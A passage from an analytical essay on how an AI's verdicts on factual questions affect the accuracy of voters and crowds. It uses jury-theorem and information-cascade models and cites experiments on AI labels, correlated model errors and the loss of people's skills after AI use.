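Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, use this model to show that, paradoxically, an electorate can make worse decisions with a better leader. They compare two leaders of voters who are right 55% of the time on their own. One leader is right 80% of the time, and each voter follows this leader with probability 20%. The other is right 60% of the time, and each voter follows with probability 5%. The threshold for these voters is 9%, so a very large electorate decides correctly 80% of the time with the better leader and almost always with the worse one.

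The paradox depends on Cato and Inoue's assumption that voters defer more to a more accurate leader. If deference stays the same, a more accurate leader never makes the majority less accurate. But the assumption is plausible for AI, because people have reason to consult and believe a system more as it improves. An AI that went from 60% to 80% accuracy while its influence grew from 5% to 20% would fit the pattern Cato and Inoue describe.

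Which leader is better for a group also depends on the group's size. In one comparison, one leader is right 60% of the time and followed 5% of the time, while another is right 70% of the time and followed 7% of the time. The more accurate leader produces better decisions in groups of up to about 139 voters, and the less accurate one does in larger groups. This is because a small committee needs the extra information, while a large electorate already has enough of its own.

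Cato and Inoue also consider voters who reason perfectly. If such voters know that the leader is more accurate than they are, they all follow the leader every time, so the majority is right exactly as often as the leader. If the leader is an AI that is right 90% of the time, each of 101 voters goes from 60% to 90% accuracy, but majority accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. I. J. Good's guarantee does not extend to the majority's accuracy, which falls even though nobody has made a mistake, because the votes no longer contain what each person knew independently. People who copy each other in sequence can lose information in a similar way.

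### How much influence is enough

If people adopt right and wrong verdicts at different rates, only the rate for wrong ones, *F*, determines whether the AI can overturn a correct majority. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, *F* was 20%. If all voters saw a wrong verdict and adopted it at that rate, the expected share of correct voters would fall from 60% to 48%, or from 62%, people's accuracy on news items, to 49.6%. This rate is very close to the threshold for overturning a correct majority, so a small change in the AI's persuasiveness could reverse the result in a large electorate.

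But those figures assume that everyone sees the verdict. If only a share *s* of voters sees it, the share of voters who are right after a wrong verdict is *p*(1 − *sF*). With *p* at 60% and *F* at 20%, a wrong verdict can overturn the majority only if at least 83% of voters see it. With the *F* of about 59% estimated for people who chose to consult a chatbot about reasoning puzzles, 28% is enough. If only one voter in ten consults the AI, a wrong verdict can't overturn this majority even if all of those voters believe it, because 54% of all voters would still be right.

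This defines the "outsized effect" more exactly. Below the threshold, a popular AI affects many individuals but doesn't change the collective decision, provided that voters are independent and not evenly split. Above it, one company's error leads the electorate to the wrong decision. Few disputes are likely to be above the threshold yet, because only a small share of chatbot conversations are about politics, but a referendum on a single technical question that many people look up on the same day could be.

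The model fits juries, professional panels and referendums on factual questions better than it fits general elections. In a general election, voters choose between parties for many reasons, including their values, and a belief about one additive rarely changes anyone's vote.

### Voters who already share their sources

The most serious objection to this case for restraint is that real voters are not independent even without AI. They watch the same broadcasters, read the same newspapers and learned the same things at school. When those sources are wrong, most voters may be wrong together, so a majority of 101 voters is right much less than 98% of the time.

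Even slight dependence between votes can make a difference. Karge shows that if a leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of following the leader. The correlation is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones. For voters who are right 60% of the time, the threshold of one sixth corresponds to a correlation of 1/36, or about 0.03. If following the leader raises the correlation above that, a very large electorate is right only as often as its leader.

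Suppose each of the 101 voters follows one television channel with probability 20% and otherwise uses their own judgment. The channel is right 60% of the time, and so is each voter's own judgment, so individual accuracy is still 60%. But when the channel is right, 68% of voters are expected to be right, and when it is wrong, 48% are, so majority accuracy is about 74%.

Suppose the AI that is right 90% of the time is now added, with deference of 30% and errors unrelated to the channel's. Individual accuracy again rises from 60% to 69%, but the AI has the opposite effect on the vote.

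| | Majority accuracy without the verdict | Majority accuracy with it | AI accuracy needed to improve the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 98% | 90.5% | 98% |
| Voters who share a channel | 74% | 92% | 68% |

The AI now often corrects majorities that the channel has misled. If the AI erred only on questions that the channel also got wrong, majority accuracy would still rise to 90%. The difference is greater in a very large electorate, where the AI must be almost perfect to improve on independent voters but only more than 60% accurate to improve on voters who rely on the channel.

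With deference of 30%, an AI's verdict can reverse the majority in a large group only if between about 29% and 71% of people are right to begin with. On questions outside that range, the verdict changes individual beliefs but not the majority view. Stating verdicts therefore improves collective decisions if the AI is right more often than the existing majority on questions within the range.

Some evidence suggests that crowds are often poor judges. On Xu and colleagues' questions, the majority's answer was right only about half the time, far less often than the AI's. Those questions included an expert-level exam that few people could be expected to pass, so the result probably understates how well majorities do on ordinary public disputes. But Condorcet's model, in which the majority of a large electorate is almost always right, is an even worse guide to those disputes. Someone who wants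 an AI to stay silent to protect the wisdom of the crowd should first show that the crowd is right about the question.

A defender of restraint can answer that broadcasters and newspapers compete and often contradict each other, so their errors partly cancel. If people gave up a dozen of these sources for one AI, the electorate would lose that protection. The television example leaves out this loss because people keep the channel and add the AI. If the AI instead replaced several channels that were each right 60% of the time and made unrelated errors, the comparison would be more like the one with independent voters.

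### Dividing the voters among several AIs

Several competing AIs could provide the same protection, depending on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a third of the voters consult each of three AIs, and each AI is right 90% of the time. Voters defer to their AI 30% of the time and otherwise judge independently, with 60% accuracy. If the AIs' errors are also independent, all three are wrong on only one question in a thousand. Even when two are wrong, the expected share of correct voters is 52%.

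Each voter could instead consult all three AIs and treat the AIs' majority answer as a single verdict. The table compares the two arrangements for 101 voters, who would reach 98% without any AI.

| Errors that all three AIs share | Majority accuracy if each voter asks one AI | Majority accuracy if every voter asks all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% |
| Half | 95% | 94.5% |
| All | 90.5% | 90.5% |

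In the middle row, each AI is wrong on 10% of questions. On half of those, all three are wrong together, and their remaining errors are independent. Having three companies instead of one then recovers only about half of the accuracy that voters lost with the single AI. For voters to do at least as well as they would without AI, the three systems could share at most about a tenth of their errors.

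When the errors are independent, asking all three AIs raises an individual's accuracy to 71% instead of 69%. But it makes the majority vote less reliable, because everyone then follows the same combined verdict, which is wrong on about 3% of questions. When different people rely on different AIs, they keep more of the disagreement that makes a majority reliable.

The errors of real systems probably overlap substantially. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) warns that simple majority voting among AIs may gain little because of correlated errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. The models are therefore not copies of each other, but these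 rates don't show how often they share an error. Sasahara and colleagues caution that the rates also reflect the number of possible answers and the models' common training data.

### What users see when AIs disagree

Asking several AIs also shows users disagreement that they would not see in a single verdict. Sasahara and colleagues study independent, equally accurate advisers who answer a question with two possible answers. They call a split visible if at least two advisers take each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there is a visible split on about 61% of questions.

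As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. With less accurate advisers, a split eventually becomes more likely, at 14 advisers if they are right 70% of the time and at six if they are right 60% of the time.

A user who takes any split as a sign that nobody knows would therefore often ignore good advice, much like a reader misled by false balance. The size of the lead shows how much to trust the majority. If 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time divide 8 to 6, six votes on each side cancel out, and each of the two left over multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. The odds that the majority is right are then about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. Before seeing the votes, a user should have put that probability at 93.8%. The split justifies some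 loss of confidence, but the majority answer is still much more likely to be right than a guess.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to such panels. In the main study, 260 people recruited online in Japan each judged 50 cases. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

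Advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task was 64% with one and 68% with three. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no detectable difference. Five AIs helped no more than three on any task. When the five split 3 to 2, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people.

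Agreement among the AIs affected deference much more than their number did. The table gives the adoption rates for right verdicts (*H*) and wrong ones (*F*) from panels of three, where the panel's verdict is the majority's answer.

| Task | *H*, all three agree | *H*, one dissents | *F*, all three agree | *F*, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
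| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimity raised both rates, and the ratio of *F* to *H* stayed the same or got worse, so people were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones when the panel agreed. Following unanimous panels still helped in this experiment, because they were right more often than divided ones.

Wrong verdicts are most dangerous to a population when all the AIs agree on them. If independent voters are right 60% of the time, a wrong verdict overturns their correct majority once *F* reaches 17%, and every value of *F* in the table is higher than that. At 58%, the lowest value for a unanimous panel, the share of correct voters would fall from 60% to 25%. A single dissenting AI would reduce the damage considerably, but AIs that share the same errors won't dissent when the others are wrong.

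Users can't tell from the answers alone whether several AIs agree because the evidence is clear or because they share a mistake. If three AIs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 730. If all three share half of their errors, it is wrong about one time in 17. Someone who checks a chatbot's verdict against two others and finds agreement may feel almost certain in either case.

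## When users also follow each other

Agreement among people can mislead in the same way as agreement among AIs. Users see from comments, ratings and shares what others have concluded. If those people consulted the same AI, its verdict reaches later users twice, once directly and once through the crowd. The harm from a wrong verdict then depends on how well the crowd would have judged without the AI, and people who watch each other can judge surprisingly badly.

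Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private hint, and 99 of the 100 hints favour B. But the one person with a hint for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can work out what that hint was. Her own hint for B cancels it, so she falls back on the 51% chance and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

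This is an information cascade, in which people follow the public record regardless of their own evidence, so their choices add no information. Each person in the example makes the best choice for themselves, and nobody is careless or wants to fit in, but each choice deprives everyone behind them of a hint. Banerjee calls this side effect the "herd externality".

### What a crowd works out without an AI

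Suppose people take turns saying whether the food additive causes cancer. Before seeing anyone else's answer, each person has a private impression that is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each then sees all the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. If the AI says nothing, people may end up more accurate than *p*, because they also learn from each other.

The first person answers according to their own impression. If the second person's impression agrees, they give the same answer. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the result depends on how people break the tie. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, assume that the second person flips a coin. When the first two answers agree, the third person joins them even against their own impression, which starts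 a cascade. With *p* at 60%, the chance of a correct cascade after two people is 48% and of a wrong one 28%. In the other 24% of cases the two answers differ and cancel out, leaving the third person in the same position as the first. The crowd therefore ends up right with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or 63%, which is hardly better than one person alone. A longer queue doesn't help, because cascades start so early. Even if impressions are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

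Two other ways of breaking ties give simpler results. If people follow the record, the second person always copies the first, so does everyone else, and the crowd is right with probability *p*. If people follow their own impression, a cascade needs a lead of two answers. Taking people in pairs, two right impressions start a correct cascade, two wrong ones start a wrong cascade, and a split pair cancels out. The crowd is then right with probability

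*p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

| When the evidence is balanced, people | *p* = 60% | *p* = 70% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the record | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Flip a coin | 63% | 75% | 86% |
| Follow their own impression | 69% | 84.5% | 94% |

All of these are far below the 98% that a majority of 101 independent voters reaches when *p* is 60%.

### One label shown to everyone

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to this model. The AI labels a news story "real" or "fake" and is right with probability *a*. Every user sees the same label, knows both accuracies and reasons perfectly. (The paper uses α for *a*, *q* for *p* and κ for the cost ratio *k*.)

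Independent pieces of evidence add up when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With *a* at 80%, the label adds ln 4, or 1.39. With *p* at 60%, one impression adds ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the first user's impression contradicts the label, the evidence still favours the label by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so the user copies it. A user whose impression agrees with the label gives the same answer, so later users learn nothing from the answer about the first user's impression. The second user and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the first. The same happens whenever *a* is at least *p*, if users resolve an exact tie in the label's favour.

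In this example the label counts as much as 3.4 impressions, so four contrary ones would outweigh it. If the label is wrong, about 600 of the first thousand users have an impression that contradicts it, but none of those impressions enters the record. Copying still raises each user's chance of being right from 60% to 80%, but it keeps the crowd from correcting a wrong label.

When *a* is below *p*, the label is weaker evidence than one user's impression, so the first user follows their own impression. If that impression supports the label, the two together outweigh any later user's impression, and everyone follows the label from then on. If it contradicts the label, the evidence so far is slightly against the label, and the second user still follows their own impression. If the second impression also contradicts the label, all later users reject the label. If it supports the label, the two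 impressions cancel out, and the third user is in the same position as the first.

Let *u* be the probability that a right label survives this process. It survives at once if the first impression is right, and the process starts again if a wrong impression is followed by a right one. So *u* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*u*, which gives

- probability of preserving a right label: *p*/(1 − *p* + *p*²)
- probability of correcting a wrong label: *p*²/(1 − *p* + *p*²)

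| | Right label preserved | Wrong label corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the label | 100% | 0% |
| Weak evidence, *p* = 60% | 79% | 47% |
| Weak evidence, *p* = 70% | 89% | 62% |
| Weak evidence, *p* = 80% | 95% | 76% |

The label's own accuracy doesn't appear in these formulas. As long as it stays below *p*, a more accurate AI is right more often but doesn't make the crowd any better at accepting a correct label or rejecting a wrong one. Once it reaches *p*, the crowd abruptly stops correcting the AI's errors, because everyone copies it. If users are right 70% of the time and the AI 69%, the crowd ends up right about 80% of the time. If the AI improves to 71%, the crowd is right only 71% of the time. The AI would have to reach about 80% for the crowd to do as well as it did with the 69% AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues found the same effect with a human leader. Everyone from the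 third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second then uses their own judgment.

This sharp drop occurs only if users know exactly how accurate the AI is. Real users act on the accuracy they believe it has, so the way a company presents a label can affect whether people copy it or treat it as one piece of evidence. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, users were right 70% of the time and the AI 55%. When users overrated the AI enough to copy it, the crowd's accuracy fell from about 77% to 55%. Underrating the AI lowers accuracy less. If people treat an AI that is right 90% of the time as weak evidence, the crowd is right 86% of the time instead of 90%.

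### When the AI should lead

An AI leads when everyone copies its label. Compared with a label that people treat as weak evidence, leading saves the right labels that the crowd would have overturned, a share of (1 − *p*)²/(1 − *p* + *p*²). It gives up the corrections of wrong labels, a share of *p*²/(1 − *p* + *p*²). If misleading a crowd is *k* times as bad as putting one right is good, leading does better when

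*a*(1 − *p*)² > *k*(1 − *a*)*p*²

or, solved for *a*, when

*a* > *kp*²/((1 − *p*)² + *kp*²)

In terms of odds, the condition is *a*/(1 − *a*) > *k* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))². For a single user who adopts right and wrong verdicts equally often, the condition is the same except that the user's odds are not squared.

| Accuracy the AI needs | *p* = 60% | *p* = 70% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, *k* = 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
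| Leading a crowd, *k* = 1 | 69% | 84.5% | 94% |
| One user, *k* = 3 | 82% | 87.5% | 92% |
| Leading a crowd, *k* = 3 | 87% | 94% | 98% |

In the additive example, the limit on *k* was about 2.7 for one user. For a crowd, leading is better than serving as weak evidence only if *k* is below about 1.8.

These thresholds don't settle whether to withhold the label. They compare a label that everyone copies with one that people weigh lightly, and in both cases the AI has spoken. The comparison with silence depends on how people break ties when there is no label. For users who are right 70% of the time, the crowd's final accuracy is as follows:

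| | AI right 60% | AI right 75% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the label | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| People treat it as weak evidence | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| No label, ties follow own impression | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| No label, ties follow the record | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If ties follow the record, the crowd without a label is right with probability *p*, and the AI has to meet only the one-user condition. If ties follow people's own impressions, the odds that the crowd is right are the square of one user's odds. The AI then has to meet the same condition as for leading, at every value of *k*, provided that its errors and the crowd's are independent. An AI that is right 75% of the time should therefore speak in the first case and stay silent in the second, even though the AI and everyone's private impressions are the same in both. The result depends on how much of their own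 evidence people put on the record before they start copying.

### Copied agreement that looks like independent support

Someone who reads the record later can't tell from the answers alone how much evidence lies behind them. Suppose ten users all say that the additive is harmful, after seeing a label that said so. A reader who assumes that they judged independently, and that each is right 60% of the time, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each user and concludes that the claim is 98% likely to be true. If the users all copied a label that is right 80% of the time, the correct figure is 80%. With a hundred users, the reader would be almost certain, but the correct figure would still be 80%.

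Readers also make this mistake without an AI. If nine people copy the first person's answer, the agreement of all ten is only as reliable as that person's impression, or 60%. Lu and colleagues show that the reader's overconfidence grows with the number of users at the same rate whether or not the story has a label. A label therefore changes what the reader overcounts. An accurate label makes the record more reliable, but the record looks the same as one based on a poor label.

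People may partly account for this. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, found that participants gave slightly less weight to other people's opinions when most of those people agreed with the AI. In the model, once everyone copies the label, other people's opinions add nothing to it and should get no weight.

### What people did with a real label

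Lu and colleagues tested their model on data from an earlier experiment, *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022), in which 538 Americans judged COVID-19 news stories, half of them true. The researchers built 480 sequences, most of them 11 people long. Each person gave a first judgment, saw the final judgments of everyone earlier in the sequence, and then gave their own final judgment. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's label before their first judgment, and in the rest they saw it afterwards, together with the earlier participants' judgments. The researchers had tuned the AI to be right on 75% of the stories but didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

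People's private impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so the label was as informative as about 18 of them. Users who knew this would all have copied the label, but most didn't. The first person in a sequence agreed with it about 65% of the time. Everyone in a sequence agreed with it in only 4% of cases when the label came first and 12% when it came later.

| | Majority right when the label was right | Majority right when it was wrong |
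|---|---|---|
| Label shown first | 71% | 32.5% |
| Label shown after first judgment | 71% | 37.5% |

Without a label, the majority was right about 54% of the time. With a label, the figures are 61% and 62% after weighting the rows by the AI's accuracy. The improvement of 7 or 8 points could be chance with 160 sequences in each group, but the label clearly moved people towards its answer whether it was right or wrong. People who copied the label every time would have been right 75% of the time. Because people were close to guessing and had almost no private knowledge to lose, the threshold for letting the AI lead is only 53% at *k* = 1, and this AI should have led unless *k* was above about 2.7.

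The label's influence did not clearly compound when people followed each other. Its effect on the majority did not change as sequences lengthened. In a second experiment, though, a label shown before people had formed a view had larger effects when they could also see other people's answers.

The 2026 analysis estimates from people's choices how heavily they weighed each kind of evidence. When the label came after the first judgment, it carried about half the weight of a person's own impression (0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67). It counted for as much as 3.5 other people's judgments, or about 6 when it came first. These are averages, and people differed. About 46% trusted their own impression much more than the AI, and about 20% gave the label at least as much weight as their impression, enough to copy it at once. The other 34% did not fit clearly into either group.

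People gave each other's answers even less weight. In the sequences without an AI, one net answer from someone else counted for about 0.12 of a person's own impression, so it would take a lead of nine answers to outweigh that impression. Extended to longer leads, the pairing argument implies that stubborn people who are each right 60% of the time would end up right about 97% of the time, after an average of 43 people had answered. An AI that led such a crowd would have to be right more than 97% of the time to improve on silence. This supports withholding more strongly than any of the textbook tie rules does, but only if people's impressions are somewhat reliable and independent.

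The data cast doubt on the assumption that people's impressions are independent. Depending on the story, between 12% and 100% of the sequences in which people saw the label settled on its answer, a much wider range than chance would produce. About a third of the sequences settled against the label, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some stories probably looked true or false to nearly everyone, so many people's impressions of them would contain little more evidence than one person's. Such a crowd corrects fewer wrong labels than the formulas imply, and is also less accurate without a label. It does worse still if most people's impressions of a story are wrong. With *p* at 40%, people who break ties by following their own impression end up right only 31% of the time, and almost any AI would be a better guide.

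### Different labels for different users

Lu and colleagues propose replacing the shared label with a separate AI prediction for each user, all equally accurate but with independent errors. Users who copy their own label then add its evidence to the record, so the crowd can outvote wrong labels. They simulated a crowd in which 60% of users gave the AI too little weight, 40% gave it too much, and private impressions were right 70% of the time. Separate labels raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when the AI was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when it was right 60% of the time.

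The simulation assumes fully independent errors, but the errors of existing models are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models, which a platform would want to use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on multiple-choice legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models must also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors kept the better models from compensating. If an AI were right 85% of the time and all its versions shared half its errors, the gain from separate labels would shrink by roughly half.

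There is also the practical objection that, to create diversity, a company with one good model would have to show some users a label that contradicts the model's verdict. Diversity is easier to defend when it arises because people choose different AIs.

### Expert review of slow cascades

The other proposal is for platforms to send a label to an expert when the crowd is slow to accept or reject it. When people treat labels as weak evidence, the crowd takes longer to decide on wrong labels than on right ones. In the simulations, sending slow cases to an expert preserved nearly all right labels and corrected about 70% of wrong ones.

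With *p* at 70%, a cascade begins only slightly sooner if the label is right (position 2.6 on average) than if it is wrong (position 3.2). A sequence that is still undecided after two people contains one impression for the label and one against, which is no evidence of an error. The figure of 70% matches a simpler rule, calling an expert whenever the first user contradicts the label. The first user contradicts 70% of wrong labels but also 30% of right ones, so if the AI is right 60% of the time, experts would have to review 46% of all stories. The simulation also assumes that experts are never wrong.

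Review also fails where a wrong label does the most damage, because users who trust the AI enough to copy its label at once show no hesitation to detect. In the mixed crowd with the more accurate AI, the rule triggered expert review in only 13% of cases, and the crowd eventually corrected 31% of wrong labels, compared with 99% when users had separate labels. People may not follow the expert either. In the 2025 experiments, the AI's label affected participants' judgments more than the opinion of someone presented as a health expert, although the researchers had invented those opinions.

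### Letting people answer first

Banerjee's model suggests an easier remedy, which is to stop the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. They then have to use their own evidence, and everyone after them can learn from it. The same reasoning favours delaying an AI's verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public information released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, and suggest that early, sketchy reports about the benefits of oat bran may have done more harm than good. Once a cascade has begun, though, new public information helps everyone, because people are no longer adding evidence of their own that it could suppress. In their example with *p* at 75%, an average of one public release per thousand people raises the chance of a correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

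The timing of an AI's label can matter more than whether it gives one. Suppose users are right 70% of the time and break ties by following their own impressions, while the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI's label comes first, everyone copies it and the crowd is right 75% of the time. The crowd is right 84.5% of the time with no label, and about 89% of the time if the label arrives after the crowd has settled. A late label that contradicts the crowd is too weak to reverse its view by itself, but it weakens the evidence for that view enough that people go back to using their own impressions.

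Lu and colleagues are less hopeful about delay. In their model, a crowd without a label copies its first member, so delaying the label preserves little evidence. A late label that is right 85% of the time redirects everyone who comes after it. If it appears after the halfway point, most of the recorded answers still show the old view, and someone who only looks at the totals will miss the change. A platform could avoid this by collecting people's impressions before showing them the label and publishing those impressions separately. The 2022 experiment could have done this with its participants' first judgments.

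Real comments can also convey more than a yes or no. Banerjee points out that herding need not occur when people's choices reveal everything they know, as a precise numerical estimate might. A user who writes "the study only tested mice" gives later readers something to check, even if that user copies the label.

The model fits labels on public posts, and chatbots' public replies to those posts, better than it fits private conversations, because someone who asks a chatbot about the additive in private doesn't see earlier answers. But if ten people ask privately and each tells a friend that the additive is harmful without saying where they heard it, the friends may mistake one AI's verdict for ten people's separate opinions.

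## How stated verdicts change later human and AI accuracy

The models so far treat *a* and *p* as fixed, but stating verdicts may change both. Users who get quick answers may investigate less, which would lower *p* on later questions. People also repeat an AI's verdicts in posts and articles, and developers train later AI systems on that writing, so an AI will learn partly from its own earlier answers. In the food-additive example, 600 in a thousand people are right if they get no verdict, so a later AI that picked up the more common view would learn the truth. After a wrong verdict, only 300 are right, so the later AI would learn the error.

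### A gain now and a loss later

In the first of two periods, the AI states its verdict on the additive and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. In the second, people face a new question, but they have done less checking of their own, so their baseline accuracy has fallen by *L*. If they answer without the AI, an *L* of 10 points, which lowers their accuracy from 60% to 50%, cancels the earlier gain.

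If the AI gives a verdict on the new question too, the fall does less damage. Accuracy with a verdict is (1 − *d*)*p* + *da*, so when *d* is 0.5, each point lost from *p* costs only half a point. The fall then has to be 20 points. But people usually face more than one later question. If they face *n* of them and see a verdict on a share *c*, the fall that cancels the gain is

*L* = *d*(*a* − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *cd*))

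| Later questions affected | Fall in *p* that cancels the gain, no later verdicts | With a verdict on every later question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 1 point |

A lasting fall in accuracy can therefore outweigh the gain even when it is too small for most experiments to detect, while a fall that wears off within minutes hardly matters.

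If the AI's accuracy also falls, by *M*, the loss on each later question with a verdict is (1 − *d*)*L* + *dM*. If *d* is 0.5 and both *p* and *a* fall by 10 points, the loss on one later question cancels the gain. This assumes that an updated AI doesn't undo the errors its earlier versions spread.

A developer could easily miss this damage because it makes the AI look more useful. If *p* falls from 60% to 50%, an AI that is right 80% of the time adds 15 points to people's accuracy instead of 10, but people end up right 65% of the time instead of 70%. When *p* is lower, it also takes less deference for a wrong verdict to overturn a correct majority vote.

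### Whether people do worse without the AI afterwards

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran the experiment closest to this calculation, with 961 US adults. Some participants got an AI's verdict on news claims and its sources, and others explored the evidence with the AI's guidance. One comparison group searched on its own, and another read unrelated news. About ten days later, 601 participants judged claims without the AI.

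| | Right at first | Right later, same claims | Right later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |
| AI verdict with sources | 84% | 57.5% | 61% |
| AI-guided evidence | 83.5% | 58% | 59% |
| Own search | 73% | not tested | 77% |

Seeing the verdict did no detectable harm compared with reading unrelated news. The two groups did equally well on new claims, and the verdict group kept about a third of its initial lead on the old ones. Compared with people who searched, people who saw the verdict scored 11 points higher at first but 16 points lower later, so a single later question would more than cancel the gain. The effect of a verdict therefore depends on what people would have done without it, and a refusal can build skill only if the user then does some work.

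Churina and colleagues report that the search group's advantage survives a worst-case adjustment for dropout, but I doubt it is as large as 16 points. They recruited this group separately, and only 46% of it came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who returned may have been more able or more interested. It also seems unlikely that participants learned enough from one short session, without feedback on their answers, to beat the news readers by 16 points.

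The results from the group with AI guidance are weaker evidence about withholding verdicts than they seem. The paper describes this mode as giving no verdict, but elsewhere says that participants received one after reviewing the evidence.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a chatbot on real photographs with false captions, using about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The chatbot asked about the image, source and evidence before giving its verdict. It raised people's accuracy scores by about 0.07 on a five-point scale. Over the next week, their scores fell by 0.10 relative to people who got no fact-check, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the fall started from a higher score, it mostly cancels the initial gain and doesn't show that the chatbot left people worse off. The decline in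 India is more concerning because it also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed. One later test in the United States gave weak evidence of the opposite effect.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, they judged news items, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items, measured straight after the AI conversations, was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI use that day, is a better measure of lasting skill, and it fell by only 7 points, which could be chance. Everyone used the AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

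Evidence of harm is stronger for problem-solving. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes, then removed it. In their better-controlled experiment on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts.

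How people used the AI seems to matter. In the fractions experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without the AI. People chose how to use it, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gap. Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar correlation in two studies of problem-solving games. People later did better on their own when the AI had explained the current position and worse when it had supplied the next move. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, likewise argues that the effect depends on whether AI replaces the thinking that people learn from.

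These results suggest that a verdict on a disputed fact teaches people little about judging the next claim. They give only weak evidence that it makes people worse at this than if they had done nothing.

### How advice could wear down shared knowledge

When many people investigate less, they leave less for others to learn from. Experiments on individuals can't show the effects of this loss, but *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models them. In the model, people need general knowledge, which applies to everyone, and personal knowledge, which applies to their own situation. For example, whether a food additive is harmful is general knowledge, while whether someone eats a lot of it or has an illness that raises the risk is personal knowledge.

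Someone who reads about a food additive to decide what to eat also learns things that can help others when shared in forums or conversation. But that person gains almost nothing from other people's improved knowledge, so only the personal benefit motivates the reading.

The AI in the basic model gives personal advice. The better this advice is, the less people gain by working things out themselves, so they make less effort. General knowledge, by contrast, makes personal details more useful, which encourages people to find them out.

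General knowledge also goes out of date. Let *X* be its precision, which is high when people's errors are small (formally, 1 divided by the variance of the errors). If everyone's effort adds *E* to this precision and change in the world adds *v* to the variance, then

next period's *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *E*) + *v*)

When *X* is 4 and *v* is 0.05, knowledge stays constant if *E* is 1. If AI advice halves *E*, *X* drops to about 3.7 in the next period and would eventually settle near 2.9. In the full model it drops further, because people with less general knowledge have less reason to make an effort.

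#### How strongly effort responds

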